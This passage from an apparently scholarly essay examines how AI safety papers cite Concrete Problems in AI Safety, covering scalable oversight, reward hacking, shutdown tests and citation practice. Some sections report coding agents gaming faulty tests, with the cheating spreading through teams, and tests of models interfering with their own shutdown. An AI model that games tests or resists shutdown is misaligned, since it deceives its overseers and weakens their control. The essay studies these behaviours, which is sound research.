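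Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question. Participants could chat with a language model that made frequent mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
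|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. However, parts of the experiment are closer to the 2016 problem than the definition is. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and most educated adults could answer the questions if they had that long, so the participants were limited by time. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which the full design would not allow. This seems to have made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it removed a major difficulty, that of judging without feedback whether one's method is reliable.

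Bowman and colleagues' decision to exclude two participants shows the difference between the definitions more clearly. One person in each group of five did far better alone than the rest, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the timed reading. Both were left out of the results because the design requires overseers who lack something the model can provide. Under the 2016 definition, there would be no reason to exclude them, because Amodei and colleagues had in mind skilled overseers with little time.

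The citation is therefore name-only. No other reference could replace it as the credit for the term, but Bowman and colleagues could delete it and keep their definition, design and results. They do not tell readers that the definition has changed.

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both papers, but the statement of contributions credits them, along with most of the other authors, only with helping to develop the models or infrastructure. This weakens the argument that the original authors were updating their own idea. Still, Amodei and Olah presumably did not object to the new definition, so it would be unfair to call it a misreading.

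The reference later changed too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, defines scalable oversight in almost the same words as the 2022 paper and cites that paper for the definition. It adds that people struggle by definition to evaluate tasks that need scalable oversight. A cleaned office would no longer qualify, since anyone with enough time can evaluate it. The 2022 paper is the more accurate reference because it contains the definition that the survey uses. If other papers follow this example, citations of *Concrete Problems* for scalable oversight will become rarer, and those that remain may be a poor guide to what the citing papers study.

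### Reward hacking

In *Concrete Problems*, reward hacking occurs when a designer's written objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes might make new ones to clean up. Amodei and colleagues describe several causes, including bugs, imperfect sensors and Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may normally indicate how much it has cleaned, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

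Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. They compare two reward functions, the proxy that the agent optimises and the true reward that people care about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under the two reward functions. In words, the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, so a change of policy that raises the expected reward under one can lower it under the other.

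They illustrate this with a cleaning robot of their own. Cleaning each of a house's three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, has a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the proxy and true rewards form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse one.

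The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The second policy earns more true reward than the first (1.5 against 0.6) but less proxy reward (0.5 against 0.6). Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if the agent may use any random policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

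The formal definition keeps the gap between what designers write down and what they want, but it drops the requirement that the bad solution be easy to find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, but if such a behaviour existed and left the dishes dirty, its existence would make the pair of rewards hackable. They also stress that a hackable reward does not mean an agent will hack it.

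The 2022 definition also merges side effects with reward hacking, which the 2016 paper treats as separate problems. Amodei and colleagues call it a side effect when a robot breaks a vase that its reward leaves out. If the true reward includes the vase, the robot's reward and the true reward are a hackable pair under the 2022 definition.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a third definition, with a different threshold. It starts with a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. This is close to the 2016 bleach example, where the correlation is good until the robot exploits it. The three definitions classify some simple cases differently. In the table, the true reward covers everything the designers want, including intact vases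 and no waste, and the robot behaves optimally according to its proxy.

| What the robot does | Amodei and colleagues | Skalse and colleagues | *Correlated Proxies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes its eyes and leaves the office dirty | Reward hacking | Hackable | Hackable if the reference policy leaves it cleaner |
| Wastes bleach but still does better overall than the reference policy | Reward hacking | Hackable | Not hackable |
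| Breaks a vase that the reward leaves out | Side effect | Hackable | Hackable only if the overall result is worse than the reference policy's |

What a paper proves can depend on which definition it uses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the third definition to prove that a repaired reward function is not hackable. The proof only has to show that an agent optimising the repaired function does no worse than the reference policy. This would not be enough under the 2022 definition, because the function could still rank two other policies in the wrong order. The paper makes substantive use of a recent definition, and its proof would not work with the looser description from 2016.

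The preprint by Skalse and colleagues does not cite *Concrete Problems*. It cites four other works that Amodei co-wrote, including one about a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points. It also repeats an example found in *Concrete Problems*, of a circuit that was supposed to keep time and turned into a radio. For earlier work specifically on reward hacking, it cites a 2022 paper by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt; Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. The resemblance between the preprint and *Concrete Problems* is strong, but both draw on a common stock of examples, and the preprint contains no citing passage to classify. A count of citations to *Concrete Problems* would miss the preprint, although the problem it addresses closely resembles one in the 2016 paper.

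### Agents that cheat on tests

By 2026, researchers were using the term "reward hacking" for cheating by language-model agents on programming tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied how this behaviour spreads. Each agent receives a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which requires a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbid workarounds and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An agent cheats if, for example, its code recognises the faulty test and returns the wrong answer.

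In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

Vaid cites *Concrete Problems* twice. The first citation, alongside a 2025 report, supports the statement that aligning agents with people's goals and rules has become more critical than ever. The second, alongside Skalse and colleagues (2022), supports the definition of reward hacking as "earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded". The wording comes from neither paper, though it is much closer to the description in *Concrete Problems*. Under the formal definition in Skalse and colleagues, the pair of rewards is hackable whenever the test is faulty, whether 7% of agents cheat or 94%, so Vaid relies at most on that paper's informal description.

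The original problem from 2016 arises because designers leave a gap in the objective, whereas these agents break an explicit rule in their instructions. The agents also use released models with fixed weights, so they are not learning from a reward during the experiment, and a passing score only stands in for one.

Some of the results suggest that the agents are doing something other than pursuing a score. Of 68 single agents who read an added sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group of team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. If so, they have misjudged what people want, which is a little different from gaming a measure. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these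 cheats in the record also cheated, although they had no sign that cheating would be accepted. This result better fits Vaid's other explanation, that agents find a method in the record that works on the faulty test.

Even so, the act that Vaid counts fits the 2016 description well. The code is literally valid because it passes the test, but it defeats the purpose of having tests. The faulty test also resembles a remedy in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues suggested building "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and monitoring whether it does. They warned that a capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. Vaid does not cite this passage and credits the tasks to a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, so the similarity isn't evidence of borrowing.

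Vaid extends an old problem to a new kind of system and adds a question about how the behaviour spreads. The citation for the definition is ceremonial rather than name-only. A reader who looked up the 2016 paper would find roughly the right idea, but another paper on reward hacking would serve as well, and the experiments use their own detailed rule for what counts as cheating. With scalable oversight, by contrast, the reference was the only right one for the term, but the problem had changed.

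### Corrigibility and shutdown tests

Soares and colleagues stated their conditions for shutdown in terms of an agent's utility function. A language model has no utility function that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to test its behaviour instead. In the simplest test, they give the model a task and a way to interfere with its own shutdown, tell it partway through that it will be shut down, and count the runs in which it interferes.

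The closest condition from 2015 is that the agent should have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed. Counting how often a model interferes gives only indirect evidence about its incentives. If a model never interferes in 100 runs, its true interference rate could still be about 3%, and it may have failed to detect that it could interfere.

Interference with shutdown is also hard to interpret. If the instructions tell the model to finish the task whatever happens and don't say whether the shutdown takes priority, a model that disables the shutdown may be following the more emphatic instruction. Researchers could check this by adding a sentence that tells the model to allow the shutdown. If interference then fell from 30% of runs to 1%, the 30% would mostly have measured how the model handles unclear instructions.

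A model could pass the simple test and fail all the remaining conditions, so these need their own tests. Researchers would have to check whether the model tries to cause its own shutdown, whether any helper agents it starts obey shutdown commands, and whether it works normally when nobody mentions shutdown. The full 2015 definition of corrigibility also rules out deceiving the programmers and requires the system to preserve their ability to correct it.

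A citation in a study that tests shutdown is substantive if the researchers use the conditions in *Corrigibility* (2015) to decide which behaviours to count. It is ceremonial if they cite the paper for the general worry that AI systems might resist being turned off, because *The Off-Switch Game* would support that point equally well. It is name-only if they call the result a measure of corrigibility and credit the term to Soares and colleagues, but define it only as obeying a request to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also narrows the definition, but it says which parts are missing, and a report of a shutdown test could do the same in a sentence.

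On this reading, the simple test is a fair extension of the 2015 shutdown problem to language models, but "corrigibility" is too broad a name for what it measures. *Concrete Problems* would be a weak reference for either, because it mentions shutdown only in passing, in its section on side effects, as an interesting problem in its own right that others were already studying.

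## Citations in introductions that set the scene

Authors often cite an agenda paper before defining a problem or describing a method. They want to say that AI safety matters, and readers expect a reference for that claim. Such a citation is ceremonial because almost any well-known work on the topic would do.

A typical example is in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, by Sun, Min and colleagues (2026). They gave six language models and 100 people three tasks (steering a drone in wind, sorting patients by urgency and investing money) to find out whether each model is consistently cautious or bold. The first sentence of their introduction cites nine references to show that AI systems are entering medicine, finance and other fields. The introduction ends by warning that developers who ignore models' attitudes to risk may deploy systems that differ from people in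 ways that "current safety protocols cannot detect", and it cites *Concrete Problems* for this warning.

The warning connects a narrow measurement to a worry that readers already have, and the reference shows that other people share it. The tasks and statistics don't depend on the reference. It also fits the sentence poorly, since a paper from 2016 can't show what safety protocols miss in 2026. At most, it shows that researchers have long worried about unintended behaviour.

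Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, review the reasons for citations like this. They call a citation rhetorical if its purpose is to persuade readers and reviewers, whether or not the cited work influenced the citing author. This differs slightly from "ceremonial", which depends only on what the text needs. Some rhetorical citations supply context, some set the new paper apart from older work by criticising it, and others satisfy demands made during peer review. A famous paper is especially useful for persuasion, because readers' likely opinion of it matters more than the author's own.

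Authors also have a practical reason to include framing citations. A reviewer may take a missing reference as a sign that the authors do not know the field, and ask for a revision. Adding a reference takes a few words, and many machine learning conferences do not count the reference list towards the page limit.

### Two subjects that attract framing citations

*Research Priorities* is hard to cite except to set the scene, because it contains little that a later paper could adopt. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) cites it once, in a table of survey papers, where it is the last of eight references for "General AI safety", next to *Concrete Problems*. Removing either reference would not affect the rest of the table or the article.

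Juric and colleagues needed a way to divide up the field, and *Research Priorities* could have supplied the four-way division by Russell and colleagues. They instead split technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance, crediting a blog post by safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their citation of *Research Priorities* would have been substantive if they had sorted papers by its division or explained why it was unsuitable.

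The section of *Concrete Problems* on distributional shift attracts framing citations for a different reason: most of its technical material comes from an older field. One of its examples is a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings that performs badly on noisy ones, often making mistakes with high confidence.

Statisticians had long had a method for one version of this problem, called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The method gives each training example a weight

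*w*(*x*) = *p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀(*x*) is how common input *x* was in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use. Suppose 90% of the training recordings were quiet and 10% noisy, while the recogniser's users will make equal numbers of each. Quiet recordings then get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and noisy ones a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If the recogniser makes errors on 2% of quiet recordings and 30% of noisy ones, its average error in training is 4.8%. The weighted average is 16%, which is what its users will experience. The method fails if the training data contain no noisy recordings at all, because there is then nothing to give extra weight to.

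*Concrete Problems* describes this method and its limits, but a researcher who uses it should cite the statisticians. A citation to *Concrete Problems* for distributional shift therefore usually does little more than name the topic. Wainwright and Eckersley cite it this way, as do Ray and colleagues.

The older field also has its own vocabulary, so a researcher in it can work on distributional shift for years without using that term. *AI Safety for Everyone* lists two influential works, chosen by citation count, on what it calls non-stationary distributions. One is about training a neural network so that its internal features do not reveal which data set an example came from, and the other is about "domain generalization".

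A citation in an introduction can also be substantive. *Concrete Problems*, for example, discusses what a system should do once it realises that it is in an unfamiliar situation, and suggests that it might ask a person for help. An author who takes up that question would be relying on something more specific than the name of the problem.

### Four papers from 2025 and 2026

Reference lists show how widely authors cite *Concrete Problems*, but not what each citation is for, so a coder needs the citing passages. The 2026 papers that list it include *The Self-Improvement Problem*, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

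A search of the preprint server arXiv for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety Amodei et al. 2016", limited to papers from January 2025 onwards, returned eight results. The table omits four of them. One was *AI Safety for Everyone*, which other sections discuss, two did not appear to cite *Concrete Problems*, and one seemed to be about protocols for controlling AI systems. A stricter sample would have included the last of these. The table lists the other four in the order of the search results.

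| Paper | Where it cites *Concrete Problems* | Mentions | In a string? | Label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer | Related work | 1 | Yes, of six | Ceremonial: the other five references also cover limiting an AI's effects on its environment |
| Wachi and colleagues | Introduction; related work | 2 | Yes, of three and of two | Ceremonial: one general remark about AI models, and one about imperfect measures that many papers could support |
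| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Section on how researchers define AI safety | 1 in the first four sections | No | Substantive, narrowly: they quote its account of the field's aim as evidence |
| Sun and colleagues | Introduction; discussion | 2 | Alone, then in a pair | Ceremonial: both are general remarks about safety testing |

Only two of the six mentions are in introductions. Authors also set the scene in related-work sections and when they discuss what their results mean. Sun and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* a second time when they recommend that developers measure attitudes to risk before releasing a model.

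Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. The AI would sit in a deliberately weak enclosure with a shutdown button just outside, so an AI capable enough to be dangerous would break out and switch itself off. Conitzer wants it to do so without changing much else in the world, and cites *Concrete Problems* with five other works on limiting such changes. *Concrete Problems* is relevant, since better ways to limit an AI's impact would make the proposal safer. However, two of the other works, Turner and colleagues' paper on conservative agency and Armstrong and Levinstein's on low-impact AI, could each support the sentence alone.

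Conitzer, by contrast, cites *Shutdown-seeking AI* in his abstract, names it as the most closely related work, and credits it with discussing much of the same arrangement. Without that citation, readers would misjudge what is new in his paper.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that generate several answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the one that a reward model scores highest. They open by saying that such systems increasingly rely on learned models to enforce safety and judge quality. They cite three references for this, including *Concrete Problems*, which was published years before the practice became common. Their second citation of *Concrete Problems* is more apt, because it supports the statement that optimising an imperfect measure can produce unintended behaviour, but the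 reference on Goodhart's law cited with it would be enough on its own. Wachi and colleagues give their own formal definition of "safety hacking", which occurs when an answer passes the learned safety check but is not safe.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is the only paper in the table with a substantive citation, and a careful coder could dispute that label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI. To show that researchers often describe the field this way, they quote the opening of *Concrete Problems* on "unintended and harmful behavior" and add three more sources, including Wikipedia. Those three would probably be enough to support the point without *Concrete Problems*, which counts against calling the citation substantive.

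But Harding and Kirk-Giannini could not have quoted just any well-known paper. They also quote a 2021 list of open problems by Hendrycks and colleagues, which emphasises long-term risks and rare but extreme ones, as evidence for a rival view of the field. Quoting it in place of *Concrete Problems* would support the opposite conclusion. Wachi and colleagues cite the same two papers side by side in their opening sentence, where the difference between them doesn't matter.

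One of the four papers has a substantive citation, so the estimated share is 25%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.6% to 81%. If the true share were 81%, a random sample of four would contain at most one substantive paper only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.6%, the sample would contain at least one only 2.5% of the time. If a coder classified the paper by Harding and Kirk-Giannini as ceremonial, the count would be zero out of four and the interval would run from 0% to 60%. Even with three substantive papers out of twelve, the interval would run from 5% to 57%.

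These intervals also assume a random sample, but the papers came from a search engine that ranks results by how well they match the query. This may favour papers that discuss AI safety at length over those that mention it once. The search covers only preprints on one server, and no second coder has checked the labels. The table illustrates how to apply the two tests, but it provides almost no evidence of how common each kind of citation is.

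### What existing counts of safety papers measured

Several teams have measured the AI safety literature on a larger scale, but none set out to learn what purpose its citations serve. Juric and colleagues counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas, using search queries they adjusted until about 90% of the results in samples were relevant. Interpretability (research on how AI systems reach their outputs) contributed most to the field's growth. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) attracted far less work.

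Three of the 11 areas (reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift) have the same names as problems in *Concrete Problems*. Growth in these areas may not reflect growth in work on the 2016 agenda, because a keyword search finds everyone who uses a term, including people who have never heard of the agenda, and misses those who study the same problem under another name. Juric and colleagues describe distributional shift as a small, emerging topic. A few years later, *AI Safety for Everyone* found that the closely related topic of domain adaptation was a significant area of work. Part of the difference may be real growth, but part is probably due to the different terms used.

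For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 and found 2,666 candidate papers. They added 117 by snowball sampling, which means following citation links from a starting set, and kept 383 in all. They then labelled each paper by the risks it addresses and the methods it uses. Someone could reuse this labelled collection to study citations, but the labels do not record why a paper cites an agenda.

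Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began their snowball sampling with 11 papers, including *Concrete Problems*. They therefore used its position in the citation network more than its discussion of side effects or exploration. None of the labels fits this use well. Another famous paper could have replaced it, though the set of 117 might have been slightly different.

In a third approach, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University groups scientific papers into research clusters by their citation links, which can reveal communities that keyword searches miss. A cluster could show that papers citing *Concrete Problems* also tend to cite one another. But the clusters cannot separate a paper that mentions another in passing from one that adopts its definition, because both create the same kind of link.

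### How framing citations multiply

Once enough introductions cite a paper, later authors can copy the reference from them. Researchers have tried to use misprints to estimate how common this copying is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 papers cite a work and 50 of them give a wrong page number. If all 50 authors had typed the reference themselves, we would expect many different mistakes. If there are only ten different mistakes, then perhaps ten authors made an error and 40 copied one, which suggests that 80% of references are copied. This estimate assumes that people copy correct references as often as incorrect ones, because correct copies can't be detected.

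Bao and Teplitskiy cite 2005 research by Simkin and Roychowdhury as evidence that many authors do not thoroughly read what they cite. They argue that specific mistakes in a reference are hard to explain any other way, but an author can copy a reference from someone else's list and still have read the paper. They also mention a study of psychology papers in which 9.5% of the citations completely misrepresented the cited work.

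The misprint method works less well now that software fills in most reference lists. Juric and colleagues date *Concrete Problems* to July 2016, although it came out in June, probably because their software recorded the date of a revised version posted in July. If fifty papers gave the July date, that would suggest a shared database rather than fifty copied references. Copied strings of references might be better evidence for agenda papers. If the same four references appear together in many introductions, in the same unusual order, the authors probably didn't all choose them independently.

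Highly cited papers also gain citations without any copying, because researchers can't read everything and tend to start with them. Citing a well-known paper to frame an introduction is sensible as well as convenient, since a reference that many readers recognise supports the claim that AI safety matters better than an obscure paper with the same content.

Language models may now strengthen the preference for famous papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine citations in 1,746 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2025. They removed each citing sentence and had six models write a replacement with the same number of references. They gave the models the surrounding sentences, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't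 have memorized the original sentences.

Another model then labelled the purpose of each citation. Of the human citations, 21% were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. The models wrote fewer contrasting citations, between 11% and 17%, and five of the six wrote more supporting ones than people did. For supporting and mentioning citations, the papers the models chose were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those people chose. For contrasting citations, the gap was much smaller, and two of the models chose less-cited papers than people did.

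The mentioning label covers definitions as well as background and general acknowledgements, so it includes some substantive citations, as the background label does in other schemes. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how many citations are ceremonial. It is also not comparable with the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, which asked authors about influence.

The comparison of citation counts may also be somewhat misleading. Liu and colleagues could match 87% of the human references to real publications, but only 40% to 82% of the models' references, depending on the model. They dropped the rest, some of which the models had made up. A model is probably more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, so dropping the unmatched references may overstate how famous its choices were. They found the same patterns when they repeated the analysis on passages where every model had produced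 a real reference. This doesn't fully remove the problem, since those may be the passages where a famous paper was the obvious choice.

Four of the six models were also more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may behave differently. Better search tools might help a model find less famous papers. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's citations were about as uncritical with web access as without it, but that result concerns the tone of the citations rather than the fame of the papers cited.

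The study did not test citations to the AI safety agendas. *Concrete Problems* is the kind of old, famous paper the models favoured. To check whether they favour it too, researchers could remove the citing sentences from recent safety papers, ask models to replace them, and count how often *Concrete Problems* appears in each version. If models cited it in 30% of introductions and people in 10%, its citation count could grow for years without anyone relying on it more. Models might also cite it less than people do, if they prefer a newer survey that is even better known.

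### A defence of framing citations

A framing citation can help readers even if the paper's argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who first encounters AI safety in a paper about drones and hospital patients can follow the reference to a list of problems. Framing citations also help connect the literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could collect papers by following links from well-known works, and links from passing mentions worked as well as any others.

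Bao and Teplitskiy ask whether science would be better off without rhetorical citations. Many people assume so, and in 2017 the journal *Nature Genetics* warned that it would reject manuscripts containing them. Nobody can observe a scientific community without such citations, so Bao and Teplitskiy simulated one.

*Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* simulates 1,000 researchers who take turns writing a paper, all drawing on the same 600 existing papers. Each researcher reads the 120 that look best, judged partly by citation counts, and cites those that exceed a personal standard of quality. They then fill the rest of a 40-item reference list with whatever is most useful for persuasion. Most of the 600 papers are of low quality in the model, so a researcher with a middling standard finds only about ten good enough and fills the other 30 places for persuasion. In two comparison versions,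 researchers cite only for quality. In one, they fill all 40 places with the best papers they have read, and in the other, they leave some places empty.

Rhetorical citing spread citations more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all papers have equally many citations) to 1 (one paper has them all), was 31% lower than in the comparison versions. The set of cited papers changed more than twice as much from one step to the next, and the correlation between citation counts and quality was slightly higher, by 0.026. When researchers cited only for quality, they kept returning to the same few excellent papers, whereas citing to persuade as well led them to include some that were merely good.

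This defence fits framing citations of a famous agenda paper poorly. In the main version of the simulation, a paper's persuasive value differs between researchers because they want support for different claims. Researchers who want to say that AI safety matters all need support for the same claim, and many choose the same paper. If so, their framing citations would increase inequality instead of reducing it.

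The simulation also adds no new papers to the original 600, so it can show one existing paper overtaking another, but not whether framing citations help a new survey replace an old agenda or keep the old one in place. Another result may be more relevant to a growing field. Bao and Teplitskiy increased the number of existing papers from 200 to 800 and left reading time and reference lists unchanged, so each researcher could read a smaller share of the literature. Citations became more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.49 to 0.64, even with rhetorical citing.

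*Societal citations undermine the function of the science reward system* (2025) takes the opposite view and objects that evidence from simulations is indirect and hard to verify. It compares scientific citations with a network of mathematical theorems, in which every link is logical rather than social. This comparison has the advantage of using real data. But because a theorem does not have to introduce its subject to newcomers, the network lacks helpful framing citations as well as wasteful ones, and the comparison cannot show how much readers would lose without the helpful ones.

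The best reference for a newcomer also changes over time. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* was a current overview of accident risks in machine learning. A reader in 2026 who follows the reference from a paper on language models will find examples about a cleaning robot and nothing about the systems the citing paper studies. A recent survey would be a better introduction, even though fewer reviewers would recognise it.

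## What the mix of citations says about intellectual descent

A paper with many framing citations looks important, and people who write short histories of AI safety sometimes also say that later research came from it. Roytburg and Miller do this before turning to their main subject, co-authorship. In their account, philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised concerns about very capable AI, and *Concrete Problems* turned these into a technical agenda. They write that "key interventions emerged" from this agenda, and name alignment, control (constraining a system's harmful behaviour) and interpretability.

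Roytburg and Miller cite one source for each intervention: a 2022 forum post on two kinds of misalignment, a 2024 paper on AI control and a 2024 review of interpretability. These sources explain what the three lines of work are. The sources would support the claim of descent only if they traced their subjects back to the 2016 agenda, and Roytburg and Miller do not say that they do.

The claim is doubtful on other grounds too. MIRI announced an agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" 18 months before *Concrete Problems* came out, so alignment research can't have started with the later paper. Interpretability is not one of the five problems. The case for control is stronger, because *Concrete Problems* suggested trip wires to catch misbehaving agents. But the title of the 2024 paper refers to "intentional subversion" by the AI, while the 2016 paper is mostly about agents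 that pursue a badly written objective.

Roytburg and Miller's data could not settle the question of intellectual descent. Their 6,442 papers date from 2020 to 2025, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the earlier work that shaped both communities. They also identified safety papers using a list of 114 keywords, drawn partly from surveys that cover the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. A field selected this way will look as if it descended from that paper's agenda.

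Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they consider citation data noisy and full of "imperfect signals of intellectual reception". That is reasonable for their question, which is whether safety and ethics researchers work together. But co-authorship doesn't show intellectual descent, since two people can write ten papers together without using an idea from the agenda papers. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that it misses the passive influence that citations can pick up.

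Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, looks back at Paul Christiano's blog post of the same name from ten years earlier. Christiano argued that researchers should study how to align an AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Morgan S calls the post a foundational text alongside *Concrete Problems*, and says it gave rise to what is now the standard way of thinking, "even if people forgot the original arguments". This claim is very hard to test, because if people forgot the arguments, their papers need not cite the post substantively, and almost any mix of citations would fit.

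Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives the agenda a smaller role. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) calls *Concrete Problems* "one early step" in a shift towards more practical and empirical research. He thinks Christiano's public writings supplied the main arguments that changed the alignment community's views. He says he will discuss the paper further in a later post, so this may not be his full opinion. He focuses on Christiano partly because Amodei, who helped formulate the new approach, published little about his views at the time. Both histories based on public writing and studies of citations tend to favour people who published their views.

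### Four claims that people run together

When someone says that an agenda shaped the field, they may mean that it stated a problem first, named the problem, recruited people to work on it, or caused later work to take the form it did. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, *Concrete Problems* is usually credited with the term "scalable oversight", but some later papers use the term for a different problem.

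| Claim about the agenda | Citations that bear on it | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It stated the problem first | The agenda's own references to earlier work | A search for older statements, including under other names |
| It named the problem | Name-only citations, and substantive ones that credit the term | Any uses of the term before the agenda |
| It recruited people | Framing citations, but only weakly | What people worked on before, and why they changed |
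| It caused later work to take its form | Substantive citations of a definition, method or argument | Earlier sources, drafts, and the authors' own accounts |

The reference list of *Concrete Problems* is better evidence of where its ideas came from than all the papers that cite it. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. In a footnote, they say that their discussion of agents that see their reward only occasionally "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them. Both ideas therefore predate *Concrete Problems*, however many later papers credit it with them.

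The easiest claim to prove is that a paper supplied a term. Russell and colleagues credited *Corrigibility* with the term "corrigible" within months of the paper's announcement, which is good evidence that it introduced the word to them. A name has some effect because people can search for it, but researchers may well have worked on the problem without the name.

Recruitment is much harder to see in a citation. Someone who left image recognition for AI safety after reading an agenda might cite it once, in a string of references, just as someone who had never opened it would. One could look for recruitment by checking what each author had published before their first paper on side effects. An author who had already written three papers on cautious reinforcement learning probably did not need recruiting. If they had written none, they did change direction, but one would have to ask them whether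 the cause was the agenda, a friend or a job offer.

People who say that later work "emerged" from an agenda usually seem to mean the fourth claim, that the agenda caused the work to take the form it did. The difference between ceremonial and substantive citations also matters most for this claim.

### How far a citation moves the odds

A citation is evidence of descent only to the extent that descendants cite the agenda more often than other papers do. Call a paper a descendant if it would not exist, or would look quite different, without the agenda, and independent if it would have been much the same anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper on one of the agenda's problems is equally likely to be either. If 90% of descendants and 70% of independent papers cite the agenda, then for a paper that cites it

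P(descent | citation) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56

The citation raises the probability of descent from 50% to 56%. Suppose that 40% of descendants use the agenda's definition of the problem, but only 2% of independent papers do. The same calculation then gives 95% for a paper that uses the definition. The table also covers the other cases, on the assumption that every paper that uses the definition cites the agenda.

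| What the later paper does | Descendants | Independent papers | Probability of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the agenda | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Does not cite it | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Uses its definition | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Does not use its definition | 60% | 98% | 38% |
| Cites it without using its definition | 50% | 68% | 42% |

If a paper doesn't use the definition, the probability that it is a descendant falls only to 38%, because most descendants don't use it either. They may have taken a method or an objection instead, or have moved on to a later definition. The last row covers most ceremonial and name-only citations. If these numbers are roughly right, a paper with such a citation is slightly less likely to be a descendant than it seemed before anyone read it, so counting it as support for the claim of descent is a mistake.

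The starting probability also matters. If only one paper in ten on the topic is a descendant, a citation raises the probability from 10% to 12.5%, and use of the definition raises it to 69%. A low starting probability seems sensible for safe exploration, because a large literature on it existed before 2016.

Errors in labelling weaken the evidence further. A classifier that detects 70% of real uses of the definition and wrongly reports a use in 15% of the other papers would report a use in 37% of descendants and 16% of independent papers. If a paper is equally likely at the outset to be a descendant or independent, a positive label raises the probability of descent to about 70%, well short of 95%.

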